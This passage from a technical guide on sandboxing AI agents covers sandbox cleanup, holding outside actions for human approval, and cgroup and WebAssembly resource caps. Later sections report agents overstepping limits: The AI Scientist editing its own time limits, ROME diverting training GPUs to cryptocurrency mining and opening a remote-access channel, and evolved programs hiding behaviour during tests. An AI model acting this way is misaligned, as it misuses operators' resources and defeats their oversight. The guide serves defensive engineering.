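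### Owners, lifetimes and confirmed deletion

Something that outlasts the calling program needs to clean up each sandbox, because the calling program is often the part that crashes or loses its machine. In DSec, a component on each host releases a sandbox's resources when the sandbox stops or its lifetime ends, whether or not the training job still exists.

A maximum lifetime catches leaks that nobody foresaw, including the kind that Sandman does not search for. Choosing one limit for all tasks is hard. In a sample from DSec, half of the containers lived longer than 17.4 minutes, and 1% lived longer than three hours. A ten-minute limit would have cut off most of these containers, while a four-hour limit would let a forgotten sandbox keep its network access and credentials for up to four hours. A short limit that the owner renews while the job is active works better than either. Paused time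 should not count toward the limit, or a long wait for GPUs would use it up and delete the work that the pause was meant to preserve.

Deletion is finished only when the service confirms that the sandbox is gone. Repeating a deletion is safe as long as the name still refers to the same sandbox. Yan and colleagues tested a simpler cleanup rule that deleted by name after any error. When the name already belonged to another job's sandbox, the rule deleted that sandbox in all 40 trials. Sandman's check of the identifier prevented this every time.

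An operator can test whether cleanup works by comparing the number of sandboxes a run created with the number still present afterwards. When the engineers did this after a short training run with Sandman's current version, the run had created 1,281 sandboxes and none remained.

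## Holding outside actions until they are checked

Rolling back a sandbox can't undo a sent email, so the check has to happen before the email is sent. An embedded interpreter, such as QuickJS inside WebAssembly, gives the host a natural place for this check because the program can act outside the sandbox only by calling host functions. The host can delay its response to a call until the check is done, and the program can't use the result until it receives it.

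### One email, step by step

Suppose a model writes a program that adds up a customer's sales and emails the total:

```js
const rows = await sales.read("customer_123");
let total = 0;
for (const row of rows) total += row.amount;
const sent = await email.send("customer_123", "Total: " + total);
return sent;
```

`sales.read` and `email.send` are host functions. When the program calls `email.send`, it stops, and the host receives the function's name, the customer's identifier and the finished text. The host looks up the mail password and the customer's address itself, so the program never has them.

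The host keeps the program's state (its variables and its position in the code) in memory or in storage. It then checks whether this user may email this customer. If a fixed rule doesn't decide this, the host shows the recipient and the text to a person. If the email is approved, the host sends it with its own credentials and returns a receipt, which the program stores in `sent`. Otherwise, the host returns a refusal, and there is nothing to undo because the email was only text in the host's memory.

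### Why a person's decision needs a suspended program

A person may take hours to answer, or until the next day, far longer than the milliseconds a database needs. A thread that blocks until then occupies memory the whole time and may reach its time limit, and the request is lost if the server restarts. TanStack's *Code Mode Isolate Drivers* describes a driver that keeps one program alive in an E2B sandbox while the host runs its function calls. The default limit of 30 seconds includes those calls, so reading an email carefully before approving it could easily use up the time.

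A suspended program needs no processor time, and the host can pause its time limit. OpenClaw's *Code Mode tool surface* describes a default limit of ten seconds per call. OpenClaw pauses both this limit and the limit on the agent's whole run while an operator decides whether to approve a shell command. The program then continues with the time it had left. Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)* explains that Monty, the software company's interpreter for part of the Python language, counts only the time it spends executing code. A program can therefore wait several days and still have a strict limit on computation.

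### What OpenClaw, Monty and Run SDK save

In OpenClaw's *Code Mode*, the model has two main tools, `exec` and `wait`, and most other tools become functions that its JavaScript can call. If a tool call takes too long, `exec` returns an identifier, and the model can use `wait` to continue the same program. When a shell command needs approval, OpenClaw instead keeps the original `exec` call open, so the model doesn't have to check whether the operator has answered.

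While a program waits, OpenClaw's default Node.js executor keeps the worker thread alive with all its variables. With QuickJS, OpenClaw can instead save the interpreter's state as a snapshot and release the worker. By default, OpenClaw gives each program up to 64 megabytes of memory and limits a snapshot to 10 megabytes. One OpenClaw process can hold 64 suspended programs, which could occupy about 4 gigabytes as live workers or 640 megabytes as snapshots. If each program waited an hour for a person, the process could handle at most 64 an hour.

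Both forms exist only in the memory of the running OpenClaw process, so a restart loses them. By default, a parked program also expires after 15 minutes idle. After a restart, OpenClaw can rerun an interrupted program only if all its calls went to tools that are safe to repeat, such as audited read-only ones.

The executor also determines whether holding calls can contain a hostile program. Code that escapes from Node's `vm` module can act without calling any host function. An older version of OpenClaw ran only QuickJS and treated all model-written code as hostile. OpenClaw now treats the code as trusted by default, so an operator who relies on held calls for protection should switch to QuickJS.

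Monty can save a paused program outside the process that ran it. Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that the interpreter holds no open files, network connections or threads, so the host can convert its whole state into bytes. The host can store these in a database and continue the program days later on another machine, from the exact call where it stopped. The saved state is much smaller than a snapshot of a whole sandbox, and Monty limits it to 256 megabytes.

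The bytes don't include files written to a temporary layer over a host folder, so if the sales program wrote `summary.csv` there, the file is gone after the restore. They also don't include objects that belong to the host, and the program gets an error if it calls those objects' methods. Monty does not check who produced the bytes, so anyone who can alter them in storage can alter the program. Pydantic recommends keeping them in trusted storage or signing them cryptographically.

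*Introducing Run SDK* (Kapoor, 2026) presents a third method, from the cloud company Vercel. Run SDK executes JavaScript or TypeScript in QuickJS, and a host function can interrupt the program to request approval. The application receives a signed token and saves it with the request. After the person decides, Run SDK restarts the program from the first line. Host functions that had already finished return their recorded results instead of running again, so the program soon reaches the interrupted call, which now receives the decision.

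| System | What it keeps during the pause | Where the program continues | After a server restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Node.js | A live worker | At the same call | The program is lost |
| OpenClaw with QuickJS | A live worker, or a snapshot of up to 10 MB in memory | At the same call | The program is lost |
| Monty | Up to 256 MB of bytes that the host can store anywhere | At the same call, on any compatible machine | The host can load the stored bytes |
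| Run SDK | A signed token and the results of finished calls | At the first line, with recorded results | The application can use the saved token |

Any of these works for approvals that take minutes. Monty and Run SDK are better for approvals that may take until the next day, because the wait doesn't depend on one process staying alive. However, Monty supports only part of Python. *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) reported in February that Monty did not yet support classes, which Pydantic has since added. Willison didn't consider such gaps a serious problem, because a model can read the error message and rewrite its code.

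### Running the program again

Restarting from the first line works only if the program does the same thing each time. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a system that resumes this way and records the arguments and result of every host call under a number. When the program runs again, each repeated call must use the function and arguments recorded under its number, or the run ends with an error. This check also prevents a second pass from sending a different email under the reviewer's earlier approval.

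A program that reads the clock or generates a random number can take a different path on the second pass. Cloudflare provides a function that records such a value once and returns it on later passes. Calls made in parallel are also risky because they may reach the host in a different order on each pass, so Cloudflare recommends making calls one after another in any program that might pause.

Repeating the program also repeats its computation. With three approvals in sequence, everything before the first one runs four times. Recorded values are limited to a million characters, so a large sales table should stay in a file, and only its path should pass between host and guest.

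Replay is riskier when guest code can write files or contact servers directly. TanStack's driver for Daytona reruns the code with the tool results collected so far, so any direct web request made before a tool call is repeated on each pass. Its E2B driver avoids this by keeping one process alive. Replay is safest when every outside action goes through a host function. TanStack's *Replay and Resume* extends the same logging to longer workflows, where the log also contains approvals.

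### Refusals and calls with unknown outcomes

A refusal can end the program or let it continue. In Kapoor's example, a refused host function returns a value showing that it published nothing, and the program continues. In Monty, the host can raise an error at the call, and the program may catch it. In Cloudflare's system, a rejection ends the run. Ending the run is the cautious choice, because a program that can continue may try to get the same result another way.

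None of these choices undoes earlier calls. If the sales program first marks the customer as notified and then tries to send the email, a refusal leaves a false entry in the database. Cloudflare's separate rollback goes through the finished calls in reverse order and runs each call's undo function, if it has one. A simpler precaution is to make the held call first and update records only after it succeeds.

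The host can also crash after sending the email but before recording that it did. Cloudflare marks a call as "executing" before it starts and "applied" once it has recorded the result. If a run stops between the two, a later approval can't resume it. This keeps the run from repeating the email, but somebody has to find out whether the email was sent. By contrast, if a remote Monty server shuts down just as the host returns its answer, the restored program makes the same call again, and the host may send a second email. The remedy, as with the repeated payments in *ACRFence*, is a reference number kept outside the saved state. The host also needs such a number when it restores one snapshot into several sessions, which Pydantic suggests as a way to explore alternatives.

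OpenClaw records that a tool has had an effect before it tries to save the activity to the session's history, so a failed save can't make the action look safe to repeat. Its developers also caution that a program's earlier calls may have succeeded even if the program expired.

### Handing over a patch

An agent that edits files doesn't need to pause at every write. The host can give it a copy of the project, as in *Steerability via constraints*, let it edit and test there, and hold only the end result for checking. That result can be a patch (a list of lines to add and remove) or a pull request, which proposes the changes on a code-hosting site for colleagues to review and merge.

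One decision then covers perhaps an hour of work. The reviewer sees all the edits and the test results at once and can judge whether the edits fit together, which would be hard from forty separate requests to write a file. No program has to stay suspended during the review, because a patch is an ordinary file. The harness can delete the sandbox and apply the patch a week later. If somebody has changed the same lines in the meantime, a person or the agent has to reconcile the two versions.

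The software that opens the pull request should run outside the sandbox. An access token that can create a branch can often delete one too, so an agent that holds the token could do more than open a pull request.

A patch may contain code that runs before anyone reviews it. Many projects test each pull request automatically, and if the test machine holds credentials, the agent's code can use them as soon as the tests start. Those tests need a sandbox too. Reviewers should check changes to build scripts and test settings extra carefully, because these often run with more access than the rest of the project.

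Handover works best when nothing later in the task depends on the held action. The sales program could write its email to an outbox folder, and the host could send it after approval. But if its next step depends on the customer's reply, the program has to stop and wait.

### Checking a whole program

Another option is to inspect a program before it runs and its output afterwards. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes an algorithm of this kind called Commit Boundary, which works as follows:

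1. **Analyze.** The software parses the model's code and looks for risky operations, such as system calls, network access and file access.
2. **Ask.** If the risk exceeds a threshold, it rejects the code or, where the operator has allowed it, asks a person.
3. **Run.** It executes the code in a container with limits on time, memory and network access.
4. **Commit.** It checks the output, writes an entry in the audit log and only then returns the output to the agent.

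Maloyan puts the overhead at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the container starts from nothing. The container accounts for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of this, which drops to about 0.05 seconds if it comes from a pool prepared in advance. These figures exclude the time a person takes to decide, which would usually be far longer.

The last step holds back only what the container returns. If the container has an open network connection, the program can send an email while it runs, before the output is checked. Commit Boundary therefore holds outside actions only if the network is closed or every such action goes through a host function.

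The person reviewing the code also has less information. The sales program's code contains `"Total: " + total`, which doesn't show what the total will be. A request made at the host call would show the actual email. However, reviewing the code can reveal what else the program would do.

In Maloyan's experiments, the algorithm and five other defenses together reduced the average success rate of attacks from 53.7% to 12.4% on a benchmark of 847 scenarios, so the results don't show how well the algorithm works by itself. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

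### Holding calls until the request is complete

A voice assistant responds faster if it starts working before the user has finished speaking, but then it may act on half a sentence. A user might say, "Email the sales total to Anna, no, sorry, to Ben." To avoid this, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, sort tools by hand into those that only read and those that change something. The software runs read-only tools immediately and holds the others until a commit point, when the user has finished speaking and the model has either moved on to a new tool call or paused.

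Until then, the model can replace a held call or remove it. In the example, it could look up the sales total while the user is still talking, prepare an email to Anna, and change the recipient before the email goes out. Processors similarly hold back memory writes until they know that an instruction's result will be kept.

With a commercial OpenAI speech model, the method reduced the average time for tasks on a simulated laptop from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds, while accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. On questions that required several searches, the time fell from 4.5 to 3.6 seconds and accuracy from 71.6% to 71.0%. Two small models that the researchers trained for the purpose became 1.6 to 2.2 times faster but lost 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

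Reaching the commit point means the user has finished asking, but the action may still be wrong. On the laptop tasks, nearly half of the attempts failed even though the software had held every change until that point. To catch wrong actions, the host still needs a rule or a person to check the call.

### Host functions that do too much

Holding a call is useful only if the host can tell what the call will do. Kapoor contrasts `orders.refund(id)`, where the host can check the user and the order, with a function that sends any request to any service. For the general function, the host would have to work out what an arbitrary request means, and the guest could do almost anything the credentials allow.

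A shell is the broadest host function in common use. OpenClaw lets a program in QuickJS call the ordinary shell tool if the operator's policy permits it. The JavaScript remains well isolated, but a person who approves `python summarize.py` approves everything in that script, so the shell command needs its own sandbox with rules for files and network traffic.

Even a narrow function can do harm with permitted arguments. Maloyan's thesis describes a table of allowed tools and arguments that is fixed before the agent reads any untrusted data. A prompt injection can't add entries to the table, but Maloyan acknowledges that it can still use an allowed tool for a malicious purpose. The host could restrict `email.send` to the customer's registered address and a fixed template with one number in it. Tighter restrictions leave less for a reviewer to examine, but they also limit what the agent can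 do.

### Approvals that become routine

People asked to approve calls to host functions can start doing so routinely, just as users accepted nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. It is better to handle common cases with fixed rules and ask a person only about rare or irreversible ones.

Settings can also remove the pause. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists three modes for shell commands on the host: never ask, ask only if the command isn't on a list of permitted ones, and ask every time. If OpenClaw needs an answer and can't reach anyone, it blocks the command unless the operator has chosen otherwise. But as documented in April 2026, OpenClaw runs host commands without a prompt by default. The approval settings for Codex in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* likewise range from "untrusted" to "never". Operators who rely on approvals should test that a forbidden call is stopped.

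A request also has to contain enough information for the reviewer to decide. In Kapoor's example, the reviewer is asked about publishing a draft but sees only its identifier, and would have to open the draft to judge it. If another program edits the draft while the request is waiting, the host publishes text that nobody approved. The host can avoid this by saving the exact text with the request and publishing that copy. It should also check that the action still makes sense before carrying it out, because a total in an email that was right on Monday may be wrong by the time someone approves the email on Wednesday.

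### Harm by reading alone

Hooper and colleagues treat tools that only read as safe to run early. That is reasonable for looking up a contact on the user's own laptop, but a request to an outside server also sends data. If the program fetches a web address that contains a customer's name or a password, whoever runs the server receives that information. If the user then changes the request, the software can discard the page but can't take back the address it sent. A host should therefore treat a function that fetches arbitrary addresses as an outside action and hold it as it would hold an email.

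The program may also use a permitted channel to send out data it has read. If `sales.read` returns every customer's sales, the approved email can include figures that its recipient should not see, and a reviewer may not notice them. Restricting `sales.read` to one customer prevents this more reliably than inspecting each email.

Credentials are easier to protect, because they can stay outside the sandbox. In Deno Sandbox, which Willison describes, the environment variable for an access key contains only a placeholder. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to approved servers. Monty's workers start with no environment variables.

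Reading a web page can also change what the agent does next, because the page may contain a prompt injection. OpenClaw marks data from the network and keeps the mark when a program stores the data and loads it in a later turn, so the model receives it labeled as untrusted. The label may make the model more careful, but it doesn't limit which functions the program can call.

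## Which resources to cap and how the caps are enforced

A program can exhaust the machine it runs on even when its host calls are held. The table below lists ten resources to cap separately, because a program can use up one while using little of the others.

| Resource | Harm without a cap | What enforces the cap | What the guest notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Other programs slow down | The kernel or the interpreter | It runs more slowly, or a signal ends it |
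| Elapsed time | A stuck program occupies its sandbox indefinitely | A supervisor outside the guest | It ends, often without warning |
| Memory | The kernel kills processes, perhaps in other sandboxes | The kernel | It slows down, gets an error or ends suddenly |
| Processes and threads | Nobody can start a new process, even to clean up | The kernel | An error when it tries to start another |
| Disk space | Other programs cannot save their files | The file system, or the size of the virtual disk | An error when it writes |
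| Output | Text fills the harness's memory or the model's prompt | The software that reads the output | Often nothing, if that software discards the excess |
| Network traffic | Transfer charges grow, or requests flood someone else's server | The host's firewall or a proxy | Slow or refused connections |
| Accelerators, such as GPUs | Other jobs wait for expensive hardware | The job scheduler and the kernel | A missing device or a failed request for memory |
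| Number of runs | Many small, permitted runs add up | The harness or the job service | Nothing, because the next run never starts |
| Money | A large bill | The harness, or a proxy that makes the paid calls | A refused call, or no further runs |

### Processor time and elapsed time

Linux enforces many of these caps through control groups (cgroups). A cgroup is a set of processes, and the kernel measures and can limit their combined use of memory, processors and other resources. *Control Group v2*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the current version. Its limits default to "max", which means no limit, so putting a program in a cgroup restricts nothing until the operator sets specific limits.

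The processor quota, `cpu.max`, consists of two times in microseconds. The setting `200000 100000` allows the group 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, or two processors' worth. Once the group has used its allowance, the kernel pauses its processes until the next period begins. The program gets no error but runs more slowly. The quota limits the rate of processor use, not the total, so an endless loop can still run forever.

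A CPU-time limit caps the total processor time a process can use. According to the Linux manual page *getrlimit(2)*, each process can have a soft and a hard limit. At the soft limit, the kernel sends a signal that normally ends the program, but the program can catch the signal and continue. The kernel repeats the signal every second until the program reaches the hard limit, then kills it with a signal that it cannot catch. With a soft limit of 55 seconds and a hard limit of 60, a program that catches the first signal has five seconds of processor time to save its results.

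This limit counts all the threads of one process together, but each child process starts its own count, so a program that splits its work among ten processes gets ten times the allowance. To cap the whole sandbox, a supervisor can read the cgroup's `cpu.stat` file, which gives the total processor time used by all processes in the group and its subgroups, and end the run when that total exceeds the cap.

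The supervisor can end the run by writing `1` to the cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file. The kernel then kills every process in the cgroup, including any that have left their process group and any that the program is starting at that moment. If each command has its own cgroup, the operator can kill everything the command started without deleting the container and the agent's unsaved files.

A sleeping program uses no processor time, so a run also needs a wall-clock limit, which caps elapsed time. The timer has to run somewhere the guest cannot block it. The run still needs a processor-time limit, because a program with 64 busy threads could use 64 times as much processor time as a program with one in the same elapsed time. A wall-clock limit can also stop a program that would normally finish in time, since the same calculation takes longer when other sandboxes are using the processor.

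### Memory

A cgroup has two upper limits on memory. Both apply to the total of the program's own data, cached file contents, network buffers and some of the kernel's records.

`memory.high` is the soft limit. When the group exceeds it, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries hard to free memory, for example by dropping cached files that it can read from disk again. It never kills a process for exceeding this limit, and in extreme cases usage can keep rising.

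`memory.max` is the hard limit. If the group reaches it and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills one or more processes, only in that group. This is called an out-of-memory kill. Without this limit, one program could use up the whole machine's memory, and the kernel might then kill a process in another sandbox.

The Linux kernel documentation recommends the soft memory limit as the main control because it gives a supervisor time to grant more memory or end the run. Without a supervisor, a program above the soft limit may run very slowly until it times out. For a short run that is easy to repeat, a hard limit alone is simpler and produces a clearer result for the model.

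The hard memory limit doesn't include swap, the disk space to which the kernel can move a program's data when memory is short. Swap has a separate limit, `memory.swap.max`, which is also unlimited by default. On a machine with swap, a program capped at 4 GiB can keep growing on disk, although very slowly. Setting the swap limit to zero prevents this.

The other setting, `memory.oom.group`, makes the kernel kill all of a cgroup's processes together. Without it, the kernel may kill a worker process and leave its parent waiting for an answer that never arrives. With this setting on, the daemon that runs the agent's commands should be in a different cgroup, or the kernel will kill it too.

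An out-of-memory kill and a hard CPU-time limit both end the program with the same signal, so the exit status doesn't show which cap it reached. The cgroup's `memory.events` file counts out-of-memory kills, and the supervisor should read it before deleting the cgroup. A model told that its program ran out of memory can process the sales table in pieces, but one told only that the program was killed may run the same code again.

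### Processes, disk and output

A program that keeps starting copies of itself, known as a fork bomb, will probably use up the machine's supply of process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. The cgroup setting `pids.max` therefore caps the combined number of processes and threads. At the cap, existing processes continue, but new ones fail to start, with an error usually displayed as "Resource temporarily unavailable". This wording can mislead a model into waiting and trying again, which won't help if the program's own processes are what fill the cap.

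An older per-user process limit is weaker because, according to the Linux manual page, the kernel doesn't enforce it for root. It would therefore have no effect in sandboxes like Amazon's Sandman, where the guest runs as root.

Some systems look for dangerous calls in the code before they run it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system that rejects experiment code containing any of several functions that start other programs or delete folders. This check catches honest mistakes early, but it only recognizes functions on its list, whereas the kernel counts every new process regardless of which function started it. The system also runs each experiment in a container with 8 GB of memory and a default limit of 300 to 600 seconds of elapsed time.

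Disk speed and disk space need separate limits. The cgroup setting `io.max` caps bytes or operations per second, and the kernel delays requests that exceed the cap. A program can still fill the disk, but more slowly. A per-process limit on file size caps each file, but a program can still fill the disk with many smaller files. Capping total disk use requires a file system quota or a fixed-size virtual disk, which a microVM usually already has.

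Temporary folders are sometimes stored in memory instead of on disk. Files there count toward the cgroup's memory usage, and the kernel can't drop them as it drops cached copies of disk files. The kernel may therefore kill a program that writes large temporary files for running out of memory, even if the program's variables are small.

The software that reads the program's output has to count it. When the output reaches the cap, that software can end the program, or discard the excess and let the program continue. Even harmless output needs a cap if it goes to a model, because the text takes up space in the prompt on every later turn. Keeping the beginning and the end of the output is often better than keeping only the beginning, since the error message usually comes last.

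### Network traffic and accelerators

Cgroups have no built-in cap on ordinary network traffic, so the operator has to count bytes or requests at the host's firewall or in a proxy. A cap can stop a download from running up charges or a faulty retry loop from flooding a public server. It offers little protection against leaks, because a password is only a few bytes long. *AutoResearchClaw* switches the network off after installing packages and downloading data, before the experiment starts.

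Newer Linux kernels have a controller called `dmem` for memory on GPUs and other accelerators. If the device's driver supports it, `dmem` provides the same hard limits and protections as ordinary memory has. But it doesn't limit how long the device computes. A CPU-time limit doesn't help much either, because a program may use little processor time while it waits for a GPU to finish. GPU jobs therefore need an elapsed-time limit or a quota in the job scheduler. If a task doesn't need a GPU, it's safest for the operator to block access with a rule attached to the cgroup. A program that tries to use the device then gets a permission error.

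### Number of runs and money

A batch of runs needs its own limits, because limits on each run don't restrict how many runs an agent may start. *CodeScientist* (2025), a research system, made five attempts at each of 50 ideas, for a total of 250. It allowed 90 minutes and $1 of language-model use for each round of debugging, with overall limits of six hours and $10. If every attempt had taken the full six hours, the batch would have needed 1,500 hours. If the $10 limit applied to each attempt, the batch could have cost $2,500.

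It is hard to rely on the agent to decide when it has done enough. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) found that an automated reviewer scored papers higher when the system that wrote them could run more experiments. An agent therefore nearly always has a reason to run another experiment, and somebody has to decide how much that experiment is worth.

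A harness that adds up charges after each model call can exceed its budget by the cost of one call, or of several if calls run in parallel. To avoid this, it can reserve the highest possible cost of a call before making it and release the unused part afterwards. Generated code may also make paid calls itself. *CodeScientist* asked its planner to prefer GPT-4o-mini for experiments because that model was fast and cheap. If the code holds the access key, it can make calls that the harness never counts. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key instead, record each charge and refuse calls once the budget is spent.

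### Instruction budgets in WebAssembly

An embedded interpreter often shares a process with the harness, so a cgroup can't limit the guest code separately. A WebAssembly runtime can limit it from within the process. In an example from Wasmtime, the host gives the guest 10,000 units of fuel, the runtime's instruction budget, and asks it to calculate a Fibonacci number. The host then notes how much fuel the guest used, refills the budget to 10,000 and asks for the next number. Eventually a calculation uses up its fuel, and the runtime stops it with an out-of-fuel error.

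Fuel therefore works as a measurement as well as a cap. The count doesn't depend on how busy the machine is, so fuel is suitable for tests that affect a model's score. An epoch limit depends on elapsed time, so the same answer might pass on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one. Epochs are usually good enough when the host only needs to stop a runaway program.

Memory can also make results vary, because a request for more memory may succeed on one machine and fail on another. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* suggests reserving the maximum memory before the program starts. If the machine has too little, the run fails at once instead of halfway through.

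A unit of fuel doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. An operator can run typical programs, see how much fuel they use and set the budget well above that. The host still needs an elapsed-time limit to cover time spent waiting for host functions.

### Four runaway programs under the same caps

Suppose a sandbox is limited to 2 processors, 4 GiB of memory, 60 seconds of CPU time, 120 seconds of elapsed time and 1 MB of output. The operator sets `cpu.max` to `200000 100000`, `memory.max` to 4 GiB and the swap limit to zero. A supervisor outside the sandbox tracks the cgroup's total CPU time, the elapsed time and the amount of output it has read, and ends the run when any of these reaches its limit.

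| Program | Which cap stops it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A busy loop on two threads | CPU time | After 30 seconds |
| A loop that only sleeps | Elapsed time | After 120 seconds |
| A program that fills another 64 MiB of memory every second | Memory | After about 64 seconds |
| A program that prints 100-byte lines as fast as it can | Output | After 10,000 lines, usually within a second |

The busy loop uses two seconds of processor time every second, so it reaches 60 seconds of processor time in half a minute. Ten threads would take as long, because the quota limits them to two processors. In standard builds of Python, however, two threads running Python code take turns, so the loop would take about a minute.

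If the operator relied on the per-process limit instead of the cgroup's total, two busy *processes* could each use 60 seconds of processor time, or 120 seconds in total, before stopping after a minute. A program that kept replacing its processes before they reached the limit could run until the elapsed timer stopped it, and could use 240 seconds of processor time by then.

The sleeping loop uses almost no processor time. With these numbers, a program reaches the CPU-time cap first only if it uses more than half a processor on average. A program that uses less, perhaps because it mostly waits for a database, reaches the elapsed-time limit first.

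The third program reaches 4 GiB after 4,096 / 64 = 64 seconds, or slightly sooner because the language runtime also uses memory. If its memory grew by less than about 34 MiB per second, it would reach the elapsed-time limit first. If the operator also set a soft limit of 3 GiB, the kernel would start to slow the program after about 48 seconds. The program might then never reach the hard limit, and the caller would receive a timeout even though the problem was memory.

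The fourth result depends on what the supervisor does when the output reaches 1 MB. If it discards further text and lets the program continue, the program keeps printing until the CPU-time or elapsed-time cap ends it. A program that prints one such line per second produces only 12 kilobytes in two minutes, so the elapsed-time cap stops it before its output reaches 1 MB.

These five caps wouldn't stop a program from filling the disk. At 200 MB per second, it could write 24 GB before the elapsed timer stopped it. The memory cap wouldn't help, because the kernel can write cached file data to the disk and reuse the memory. This sandbox also needs a disk quota and a process limit.

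### Models rarely refuse to use too much

A model could in principle limit resource use itself by declining to write code that exhausts the machine. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested this in July 2025 on seven OpenAI and Google models with code interpreters, which are sandboxes run by the model's provider. Its benchmark, CIRCLE, contains 1,260 prompts that ask for heavy use of processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty make the request openly, and the other 1,200 combine each of 60 requests with each of 20 cover stories, such as a developer who needs a load to calibrate a test system.

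The models ran the code in their interpreters, and GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models tested, sorted the results. It refused 0.5% of the prompts, or about six. o4-mini had the highest refusal rate, 7.1%, but also carried out the most requests, 70.2%. Some models offered a safer alternative or asked a question first, but OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, completed 40.5% of the requests.

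Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview refused 4.8% of the CIRCLE prompts, while 65.1% ended in a timeout. Google documented a 30-second limit for its interpreter, and one of the prompts asks for a loop that runs for 90 to 150 seconds. That loop can't finish within the limit, even if the model doesn't refuse to run it.

The results are not evidence that these interpreters were unsafe. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory, so a completed request may have been heavy but permitted. Many requests were also reasonable. For example, a developer might well want to create a million data objects and see how much memory they use, so refusing that request would have been unhelpful.

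Newer models may refuse more often, but refusal rates are hard to compare. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed CIRCLE and twelve other sets of malicious-code prompts. The sets define harm differently, and none reports a statistic on whether different judges label the same answer the same way. Young and Moody also cite their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for information about malicious software but complied considerably more often when asked to write it, so a model's caution in conversation does not reliably predict what it will run.

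Even a model that refused every harmful request would still write bugs, which could include an accidental fork bomb.

### Time limits that an agent could edit

Sakana AI encountered several runaway programs when it built The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) acknowledges that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing".

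In one run, the system wrote experiment code that started itself again, and the number of Python processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. A process limit would have contained the first mistake, and a disk quota would have contained the second.

Some experiments also exceeded the researchers' time limit. The system sometimes tried to extend the limit by editing the code, rather than making the code faster. Sakana AI published examples of these edits with its announcement. Neither account reports that an edit gave the system more time.

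These edits don't require any intent to escape, because the system's job was to change code until an experiment succeeded, and a time limit in that code is one more line that can cause a failure. The freedom to edit also helped the researchers, who had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates. The system noticed and fixed the error in every successful run. An operator can keep that benefit by leaving the experiment's code editable and enforcing the time limit from a separate process that the guest can't change or stop.

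An agent can still have some control over its limits. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), a coding agent chooses the timeout for its statistical analyses, up to a fixed maximum. Linux's soft and hard limits work similarly. An ordinary process can raise its soft limit as far as the hard limit, and can lower the hard limit but never raise it again. A process with the right administrator privilege can raise both, which is a reason not to give the guest that privilege.

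Cgroups have a similar rule for guests that need to manage their own processes, such as an agent that runs containers inside its sandbox. The operator can let the guest create subgroups and divide its allowance among them, but should not let it write to the files that set its own group's limits. The subgroups' combined use then can't exceed those limits, whatever the guest does within them.

Enforcement also has to continue while the program runs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a 2001 experiment with small programs that copied themselves and evolved. To keep copying rates from rising, the researchers tested each new variant separately and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it. A short trial run of generated code has the same weakness, because the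 code may behave differently afterward.

### Mining cryptocurrency on training hardware

A cap limits how much of a resource a program uses, but not what the program does with it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report from Alibaba teams on an agent model called ROME, describes a case where this mattered. During reinforcement learning, the model practised tasks by calling tools and running code in sandboxes. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems, as well as traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

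The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker, but the violations returned at irregular intervals in several runs. The engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They also found in the logs the agent's tool calls that caused the traffic. The agent had diverted some of the training GPUs to mining and, in another case, had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address. The tasks did not ask for or require either action.

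The engineers describe this behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning combined with free use of tools. The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent's own actions caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence about why it took those actions.

A usage cap would have limited the loss, but it might not have revealed the mining, because training also keeps GPUs busy for hours. The first warning came from the firewall, not from the training measurements. If the sandboxes had been able to contact only the servers their tasks required, the mining software could not have exchanged data with the outside. Withholding GPUs from tasks that don't need them would have left those sandboxes with no GPU to divert. For tasks that do need one, the operator can compare each sandbox's GPU time with what its task should require, and investigate sandboxes that use much more.

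## Setting limits when demand is unpredictable and machines are shared

A memory cap of 4 GB stops a runaway program, but it also kills a legitimate test suite that needs 5 GB for two seconds. A cap of 8 GB would let the tests finish, but if the operator reserves 8 GB for every sandbox, most of the machine's memory will be unused nearly all the time. Choosing a cap is hard because an agent's memory demand changes from one command to the next, and nobody knows in advance which commands the model will request.

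### Short bursts above a low baseline

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memory coding agents use when nothing limits them. The study ran Claude Code on software-engineering tasks in separate containers and recorded memory and processor use every second. The data cover 144 runs, with 111 tasks run on the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 of those tasks also run on Claude Haiku 4.5.

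Early in a run, the harness and its runtime used about 185 MB. Most of the variation above that came from commands. Running tests or installing packages raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB in bursts of one or two seconds. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical-imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, about 15 times the average. Processor use averaged only 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM, so a machine running these agents would run out of memory long before it ran out of processor capacity.

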